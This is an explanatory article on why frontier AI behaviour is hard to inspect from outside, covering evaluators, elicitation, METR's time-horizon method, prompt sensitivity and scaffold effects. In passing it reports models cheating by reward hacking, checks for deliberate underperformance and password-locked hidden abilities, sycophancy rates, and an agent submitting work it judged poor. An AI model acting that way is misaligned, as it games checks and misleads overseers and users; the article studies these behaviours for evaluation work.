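# Why Frontier AI Behaviour Is Hard to Inspect from Outside

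## What an outside evaluation consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each tests its own models before release. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model but isn't part of the company that built it. Outside evaluators are needed mainly for the same reason as auditors, because a company has an interest in the results of its own tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes the first year of work at the British government's testing institute, lists independent checking of company claims as the first benefit. The institute also thought the science was too new for any test to certify a model as safe.

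### Who tests, and for what

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, and whether that could lead to people losing control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models.

The British and American governments each run a testing body. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute tests whether models could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, whether they can manipulate people's beliefs, how well they act without supervision, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation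 (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI also tests Chinese models. It has assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and in July 2026 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with UK AISI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

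Other evaluators have no official standing. Epoch AI, a research group, runs benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) on many companies' models and publishes the results. It also builds tests from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Apollo Research, in London, looks mainly for deception. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post advising AI companies, names Apollo, METR and the two government institutes as outsiders to whom companies should offer models before release. University groups write many of the benchmarks that others run. SWE-bench, a widely used set of real programming problems, came from Princeton.

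These bodies evaluate two things: capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. A capability evaluation might test whether an AI system can break into a company's network, while a propensity evaluation might test whether a system asked to fix a program will instead tamper with the tests that check the fix. One evaluation can cover both. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it measured the difficulty of the tasks the model could finish and also had an AI system read through the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

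Refusals show why the distinction matters. Suppose a model scores zero on a hacking test because it declines to write attack code. That score is decent evidence of what the model tends to do when a stranger asks, but almost no evidence of what it could do if someone trained the refusal away.

### A score belongs to a whole set-up

Nobody measures "the model" alone. A trained model only turns text (or images) into more text, and to get a number out of it an evaluator has to choose a good deal else. The result is a function of all the choices:

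score = f(model, prompt, scaffold, budget, environment, tasks, scorer)

- The *model* is one exact version, down to the checkpoint, a saved copy from a particular moment in training. In practice the service that runs it counts too. Epoch AI sent the same test to the same freely available models through different hosting companies and got different scores. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three settings performed alike.
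- The *prompt* is the text that sets the task and tells the model how to answer.
- The *scaffold*, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model working inside a scaffold, taking many steps towards a goal, is an agent. The scaffold usually also fixes the temperature, a setting that governs how much chance enters into the model's choice of words.
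- The *budget* is the amount of text, counted in tokens (word fragments), that the model may read and write before the evaluator stops the run. A run is one attempt at one task.
- The *environment* is the computer system in which an agent works, with its files, programs and network connections. A faulty one can make a task impossible, or leave the answer where the agent can find it.
- The *tasks* are the problems the evaluator chose, which stand in for some wider class of work.
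- The *scorer* is the rule that turns an attempt into a mark. It may be an answer key, a set of software tests, a second AI model with a marking guide, or a human expert.

Most models' output also varies by chance from one run to the next. An evaluator who runs each of n tasks k times therefore estimates f by averaging n × k marks, and the error in that estimate shrinks as the number of runs increases.

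Two models' scores are comparable only if the other six terms match, and across organisations they seldom do. Even when they match, no single set-up works well both for ranking models and for finding out how much the best ones can do. Epoch AI points out that one standard scaffold suits a ranking, while finding out what the best models can do requires using the leading commercial products as scaffolds, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

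The function also distinguishes capability from propensity more exactly. A model's capability on a given set of tasks is roughly the maximum of f over every prompt, scaffold and budget that a determined user might try. Its propensity for a behaviour is closer to the average rate at which that behaviour appears across the prompts and scaffolds people actually use. A clever prompt that doubles a score therefore improves an estimate of capability, but it makes an estimate of propensity less accurate if no ordinary user would write that prompt.

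### Elicitation

Elicitation is the search for a model's maximum, the best performance it is capable of. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and what better elicitation would have drawn out. No one can tell from a test result how large the gap is, because the search may have stopped too early. The methods UK AISI lists include rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature, training the model further (fine-tuning), breaking its safeguards and building better scaffolds. Even with all of these, the institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come near the ceiling a well-motivated user might reach.

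METR's guidelines (2024) include a procedure for deciding whether a failure is the model's own or an artefact of the set-up. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set, used for experimenting, and a test set, which yields the score. Without this division, the evaluator would tune the scaffold to the problems that determine the score, and would overstate the model's ability. The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them.

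Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A little training or a small repair would prevent these failures on almost any task, so METR has the evaluator correct them even on the test set, either by fixing the problem and re-running or by counting the run as a success. Real failures, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce these on the development set but leaves them uncorrected on the test set. Other failures fall in between because they involve trade-offs. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Checking less would improve its performance on that task but worsen it on some others.

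A failed run can count as a success because the aim is to estimate what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work by somebody else, such as a thief who has stolen it or an employee who can retrain it. The guidelines also suggest checking the evaluator's procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to see whether the procedure uncovers that ability. METR said that its way of sorting failures was based on experience and informed guesswork, and that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules.

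### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, follows the same outline. It is the length of task that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation and the working procedure.

Human times come first. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.) It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to each agent's successes and failures. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

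P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

and the fit supplies the two unknowns, h and β. Where t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β expresses how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. It also fixes the horizon at other levels of reliability: the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). To take invented numbers, an agent with h of two hours and β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of only about 24 minutes.

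The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that this does not hold between about 2 and 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

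METR starts by arranging access to the model. For an unreleased model, the staff set up access controls and work through the quirks of a new interface. For a model whose weights anyone can download, they must find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the data, because the tasks are private. The staff then choose a scaffold during elicitation on a small development set. The candidates include ReAct (a plain loop of reasoning and acting) and commercial coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The staff adjust the scaffold until the spurious failures are gone.

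Then METR launches six independent runs of every task in the larger test set, each with a limit on tokens and time. It puts the total at about 1,000 runs, but this is a loose figure, since six runs of each of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed would make 1,368. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any single task. If the true rate is one half, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. The horizon is steadier than these single-task estimates because the curve pools all the tasks.

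After the runs finish, METR looks for reward hacks, in which the agent earned points by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the final scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, because an agent that runs out appears less capable than it is.

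The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks turn out to need repair, and runs have to be restarted. The result is still rough, with a historical error of about a factor of two in each direction, according to a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's view that such capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

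### What the developer has and the outsider lacks

The company that built the model has an easier job at nearly every step. It holds the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, so its staff can retrain the model, remove its refusals or study its internal workings. An outsider typically sends text through an interface and reads the reply, though developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The company also holds the training records and can look up whether a test's solutions were in the training data, which an outsider has to infer from signs such as long verbatim quotes from a published solution.

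A developer can also compare the new model with earlier checkpoints under identical conditions. Outsiders lose access even to models they once had. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer publicly available (METR, 2026). Finally, the developer has enormous computing capacity and can repeat a test with a larger budget whenever a result looks doubtful. In its 2024 guidelines, METR assumed that the companies would have significantly better agents than the basic ones it could offer.

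An outsider can learn some of this by asking the developer. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher as well as its own tests. But part of the evidence then comes from the company being evaluated, and in the Mythos evaluation Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

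The government institutes can bring in national-security specialists, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. They also have limited time to test before a release. UK AISI's fastest tier of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the institute has low confidence that such tests reach a model's most advanced capabilities.

METR had the same difficulty in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR (2026) reported that the tasks were not enough to establish a bound. METR still judged the model to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this.

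## How prompt wording and answer format change the result

The prompt is the easiest part of a set-up to change, and early results suggested that trivial changes could make a measurement unreliable. In 2023 Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr altered only the formatting of test questions, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. An older model's accuracy changed by up to 76 percentage points (cited in Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*).

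Su and colleagues tested a smaller change, the character that separates the solved examples many benchmarks put before the real question. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, and kept everything else fixed. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B, three small models whose weights anyone can download. A Llama model almost nine times larger still varied by 16 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" between the examples and 33% with "?". By choosing the character, Su and colleagues could put any of the models at the top of the ranking.

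Each of these figures is the gap between the highest and lowest scores across 30 choices, and that gap tends to grow with the number of variants tried. GPT-4o averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Its worst score was about four standard deviations below that average, so a few characters must have caused most of the loss in performance.

### Why the output changes

A language model converts the whole prompt, including its layout, into tokens and uses all of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Changing even a separator therefore shifts the probabilities. Usually the answer stays the same, but it can change when two options are nearly tied. Suppose (with invented numbers) a model gives option B, the correct answer, a probability of 41% and option C 39%. At temperature 0, where the model always produces the most probable token, a shift of two percentage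 points from B to C changes its answer to C, and it loses the mark for that question.

Layout can also help a model find the relevant part of the prompt. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value belonging to one key. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. With a line break instead of a space, a measure of how strongly the model drew on the correct key rose by 25%. The test covered one model and one artificial task, so it explains the effect only in part. But it is consistent with the remedy that worked best, which was naming the separator in the prompt. That raised average scores on all three benchmarks, by between 1.5 and 28 points.

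Models can also favour a particular position or letter in a list of options, regardless of the answer there. Some of the apparent change in results comes from how the evaluator marks the answers rather than from the answers themselves.

### How much of the effect comes from marking

To mark a multiple-choice test automatically, an evaluator has to turn the model's output into a letter. One method, which takes little compute, picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having the model write an answer. Another has the model write a reply and then searches the text for a fixed pattern, such as "Answer: B". Either method can mark a correct answer wrong if the prompt leads the model to phrase its reply differently.

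Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity came from crude marking. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They marked the answers by the usual crude methods and also with a second AI model, which was given the question and the correct answer and judged whether each reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under crude marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the second model did the marking.

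Rankings became steadier too. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For K models it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Among four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.31 with crude marking to 0.92 with the judge. When two neighbours out of four swap places, ρ is 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of prompts gave exactly the same order.

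This is strong evidence against the early alarm, and it probably applies to the separator results as well. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge across Su and colleagues' separators, but 83% across Hua and colleagues' templates when a judge marked the answers. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups differ in other ways (Hua and colleagues' templates did not depend on a separator between examples). Still, the first set-up evidently understated how many of the questions the model could answer.

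But better marking removes only part of the effect. For the same four models, the correlation on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions received the same mark under every template, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Wording therefore changed many individual answers even where the average stayed about the same, because the questions gained under one template roughly offset the questions lost. This is reassuring for someone who wants a total score, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model can solve one particular dangerous problem.

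### What a test of 198 questions can show

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort, with different prompts and temperatures, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It found that this gap was not statistically significant, and that scores varied by about as much when the implementation stayed the same, even though six points would look like a large gap on a leaderboard.

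The arithmetic is short. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.0 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 4.2 points. A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so the threshold here is about 8.3 points. For a two-point difference to be significant, the test would need about 3,400 questions.

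However, when two prompts are tested on the same questions, their scores are not independent, because an easy set of questions raises both. A paired comparison therefore ignores questions the model gets right under both prompts or wrong under both. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only under the first prompt, and c the number it gets right only under the second. The difference in score is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of questions, and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. A six-point difference on 198 questions is a net change of 12 questions. If b is 16 and c is 4, the standard error is 2.3 points and the difference is significant. If b is 31 and c is 19, the standard error is 3.6 points and it isn't. An evaluator who records only the two totals can't tell these cases apart.

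Even a significant paired difference may not come from the wording, because two runs of an identical prompt will also disagree on some questions. The evaluator has to run each prompt several times to know how much disagreement to expect by chance.

### Newer models and models with tools

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed prompts in ways that left the correct answer the same, including typos, extra spaces, added personas and paraphrases. They measured the largest drop in score from each group of changes. Averaged over the groups and six multiple-choice benchmarks, this drop was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 points for GPT-5. Typos and other damage to words caused the largest drops, at 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Paraphrases lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Among six open models, a single change altered the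 ranking in 63% of cases.

These losses are somewhat inflated. Each is the worst result in a group, and Romanou and colleagues ran every variant only once, so a low score that occurred by chance is counted as sensitivity to the prompt. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made its results worse. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on medical questions phrased in four styles of clinical documentation, and agreement between its answers was 0.947, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.964, while weaker open models often changed their answers.

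Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in marks into two parts. If a model answers question i correctly under a share pᵢ of the wordings, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variation in a model's answers comes partly from some questions being harder than others, and partly from the model getting the same question right under one wording and wrong under another. Wording accounted for about half of the variation for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. This share can be high even when scores barely change. On a benchmark where a model gets nearly everything right, questions differ little in difficulty, so the few answers that change with the wording make up much of the remaining variation. Romanou and colleagues give the same explanation for the high shares on MMLU and GPQA.

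These results suggest that for strong models answering short questions, ordinary rewording usually moves a capability score by a few points. That is enough to reorder models with similar scores, but not to hide a large difference in ability.

Wording can do more when a model has to decide what to do before it answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models tools that returned correct answers to questions about molecules. Asked how many heavy atoms a molecule contained, Qwen3-8B used the tool under four of five wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. A model's accuracy under a wording w is

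accuracy(w) = a₀ + c(w) × (a₁ − a₀)

where c(w) is the share of attempts in which it calls a tool, a₁ is its accuracy when it does and a₀ its accuracy when it doesn't. (The two accuracies can vary with the wording too.) If a₁ were 98% and a₀ 50%, a wording that cut tool use from 90% to 60% would cost 14 points, with no change in what the model knows.

In the molecule tests, the difference in accuracy between two models typically varied by 17 points across prompt wordings when the models had to call the tools, and by 2 points when the prompt already contained the tools' results. The interface is partly responsible, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not detect this increase in the molecule tests when three of the model families called tools through their own built-in format. Commercial agents normally use such formats, so the 17-point figure is a poor guide to how much comparisons between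 them vary with wording.

### Tests of behaviour

So far there has been a correct answer, and better marking could recover it. Tests of propensity often lack that anchor, and here the answer format has large effects even in strong recent models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, analysed 60,112 scored evaluations of six models in their February 2026 versions: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. He used four safety benchmarks:

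- BBQ tests for social bias. In some of its questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the right reply is that one can't tell.
- TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar.
- The sycophancy benchmark measures whether a model sides with an opinion because the user holds it.

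Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of these, a ReAct loop and a pair of agents in which one criticises the other, each lowered the pooled share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Both drops were small enough to count as equivalent to no change under the two-point margin Gringras had registered in advance. The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

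In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions. Further calls to the same model, the "workers", each answer one sub-question without seeing the original, and a last call combines their answers into a final choice. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, but the splitting step usually dropped the options. In a sample of 150 tasks, Gringras found option markers in 75 of the prompts that went into the splitting step and in only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached the workers. The workers were in effect answering open questions, and the last call had to fit their answers to the options.

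He then put the options back into every worker's prompt and re-ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and none for Llama 4. The missing options seem to explain much of the drop, at least on these two benchmarks. An evaluator who saw only the 7.3-point drop might have concluded instead that splitting up tasks weakens a model's safety training.

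This led Gringras to test format directly. Five of the models answered 220 matched questions, once with options and once without.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
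| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the answer format moved measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points. Removing the answer options raised the safety scores but lowered the MMLU score, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. For sycophancy, Gringras suggests that the options show the model the flattering answer, whereas in the open format it has to produce its own answer.

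These averages combine very different results from individual models. Opus 4.6 gave non-sycophantic answers 42% of the time with answer options and 75% without, while GPT-5.2 went only from 57% to 60%. GPT-5.2 was therefore the least sycophantic of the five models with options, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic without them. Scaffolding also had opposite effects on different models. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. The pooled change of 0.4 points would have been useless for predicting either model's change.

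Gringras acknowledges that the two formats were marked differently, which seriously complicates the comparison. A program extracted the chosen option from each multiple-choice answer, while a judge model marked the open answers. If the judge was lenient, the open format would look safer even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. An AI audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient marks, but that is a small check, and no human re-marked the open answers blind. The table therefore compares the combined effects of format and marking. Marking can matter this much. When Gringras replaced the judge with a keyword search for refusals, four of five exploratory findings in the scaffold study appeared, reversed or grew too large.

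Other limits affect the exact numbers. The sycophancy comparison uses 70 questions written by an earlier Claude model. Gringras also built his testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points without that model. He did not test deception or dangerous capabilities, so it is unknown whether format matters as much there.

### Questions without a right answer

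When a prompt asks for an opinion, the model may have no stable answer to measure. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual tests with questionnaires about politics and values, using models from four open families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. The two scores were almost equal when words were replaced with near-synonyms (0.938 for factual questions and 0.933 for opinions), but they differed more when the layout changed (0.873 and 0.743).

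Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, reducing consistency to 0.485 on factual questions and 0.328 on opinions. These two figures look too low. Small models from the same four families got 83% to 90% of ARC-Challenge right in Hua and colleagues' tests, and a model that keeps finding the right answer must be choosing the same content most of the time. The count may have compared the option letters, which change when the options move, rather than the answers themselves. The gap between facts and opinions also appears under the other kinds of change, so it doesn't depend on how the reordered answers were counted.

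Wording can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models endorse a claim when the user asserts it confidently. The increase was 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 points under three families of prompts. Assertive users got more agreement under all three, but an estimate based on only one family could have been off by a factor of two.

### What an evaluator should do about it

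The obvious remedy is to use several prompts and average. Suppose an evaluator uses m wordings and runs each k times. On a fixed set of questions, the variance of the average is

σ²(wording)/m + σ²(run)/(mk)

where the first σ is the spread between wordings and the second the spread between runs of the same wording. More runs of one prompt shrink only the second term. If the two spreads were 3 and 2 points, twelve runs of a single prompt would leave a standard error of 3.1 points, while two runs each of six prompts would cut it to 1.4 at the same cost. Two runs per prompt is also the minimum for separating the effect of wording from chance.

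The average suits a test of propensity. Such a test should also include open questions, with people checking a sample of the judge's marks. A test of capability needs the best prompt instead, which is hard to identify. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random subsets of a benchmark, using three small open models. Even with 200 questions in each subset, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five. If an evaluator picks the top prompt and reports its score on those same questions, the score partly reflects luck. Choosing the prompt on development questions and scoring it on separate test questions, as METR recommends for scaffolds, solves this problem.

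Whatever the purpose, the report should give the lowest, average and highest scores, along with the number of prompts, since the range depends on that number. It should also give some measure of uncertainty, which is still uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

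Finally, the evaluator should publish the exact template, the temperature and the marking rule. Epoch AI looked at how four common software libraries run GPQA-Diamond and found four different templates, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. One template asks the model to think step by step, while another asks only for the letter of the answer. All four libraries produce a GPQA-Diamond score, so a reader can't tell which template was used unless the evaluator publishes it. The evaluator can publish the template even when the questions have to stay private.

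## How the scaffold and the test environment change the result

The set-up for a multiple-choice test is mostly the prompt template, but an agent's results also depend on its scaffold. A model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold controls its entire input.

### One run, step by step

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent run as a loop. At step t, the scaffold selects part of the full record so far, sₜ, and sends that part, c(sₜ), to the model. The model replies with an action aₜ, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes into the record to give sₜ₊₁. Because the model receives only c(sₜ), it can't use anything in the record that the scaffold left out, however capable it is.

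A run starts with instructions that set the task, list the tools and often prescribe a way of working. Claude Code and Codex have long instructions, including advice to keep to-do lists, and people mostly use both products interactively. METR ran its own tasks in both for *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report offering further help, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR tentatively suggested that the model is reluctant to un-tick items on a list.

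To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the scaffold parses it, runs the command and returns the output. A fault at any of these steps can end the run. Starace (2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*) lost about 300 runs of Claude models because, after a failed attempt to fetch a web page, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's own software library couldn't read. The testing software also couldn't combine Google's search tool with the other tools until Starace patched it.

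As the record grows, it exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once, and the scaffold has to trim it. Trimming can lower scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions, because the agent has to work out the rules by playing and needs what it learned on earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a method called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as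 many tokens.

Retries are a duller matter, but they affect every long run. Requests time out, hosting companies refuse them at busy moments, and replies arrive cut off. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it tried each question up to three times and then marked it wrong, and refusals alone substantially lowered some hosts' scores. (Epoch AI doesn't use this rule for the results it publishes on models.) Suppose that each step carries a small chance q of a fault that ends the run. The chance of getting through n steps is then

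P(no fatal fault) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If a scaffold has a 1% chance of failing at each step, a 5-step run finishes without a scaffold failure 95% of the time, and a 50-step run only 61% of the time. Harder tasks usually take more steps, so an unreliable scaffold can produce the same pattern of results as a model that struggles with hard tasks.

Finally, a run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time. Vats and Golev's ICML 2026 paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the most common failures differed across three open-source scaffolds. In OpenHands-SDK they were mostly faulty checking and exhausted turn limits. In OpenCode the agent tended to idle until time ran out, and in Goose most failures were errors of reasoning. Each pattern appeared with both models tested, which is good evidence that it came from the scaffold. A correct submission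 can also be marked wrong. METR had to re-score runs in Claude Code and Codex because its scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained an extra space or line break.

### A controlled comparison on GAIA

These examples show how a scaffold can cause failures, but measuring the effect requires running the same models on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Starace did this with GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for a general assistant that call for web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. Five models attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds:

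- ReAct, the plain loop that METR also uses.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model plays three roles. The planner splits up the task, the actor carries out the parts with tools, and the rater reviews the progress and accepts it or asks for a revision.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without any tools and then receives that plan in a fresh prompt, with tools, to carry it out.

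A model's scaffold gap is its accuracy in its best scaffold minus its accuracy in its worst, in percentage points. The error with Anthropic's library affected only Claude models, so Starace calculated the gaps twice, once counting the affected runs as failures and once leaving them out.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
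| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap is between 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, but the higher figure leaves out the faulty runs. Counting them as failures lowers it to about 70%, which penalizes the scaffold for a bug in someone else's library. Leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest, yet the bug struck when the model fetched web pages, and questions that need a lot of fetching are probably harder. Without the bug, the gap would therefore most likely have been between 14 and 28 points.

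Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This was reasonable, since a strong model should be able to plan and check its work without being told to. Among the Claude models, the prediction held on the easy questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. This may be because only strong models can make use of a better scaffold on hard tasks. If so, the elicitation gap is likely to persist for capable models on difficult tasks, which is where it matters most to an evaluator.

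The small gaps in the table deserve less attention. A best score minus a worst score can't be negative, so chance alone produces a gap even if the scaffolds are equally good. For three independent scores with the same true value and a standard error σ, the expected gap is

E(gap) = 3σ/√π ≈ 1.7σ

With 86 questions, a standard error of about 3 points is realistic, so the expected gap from luck alone is 5 points. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap on Level 2 could be mostly luck.

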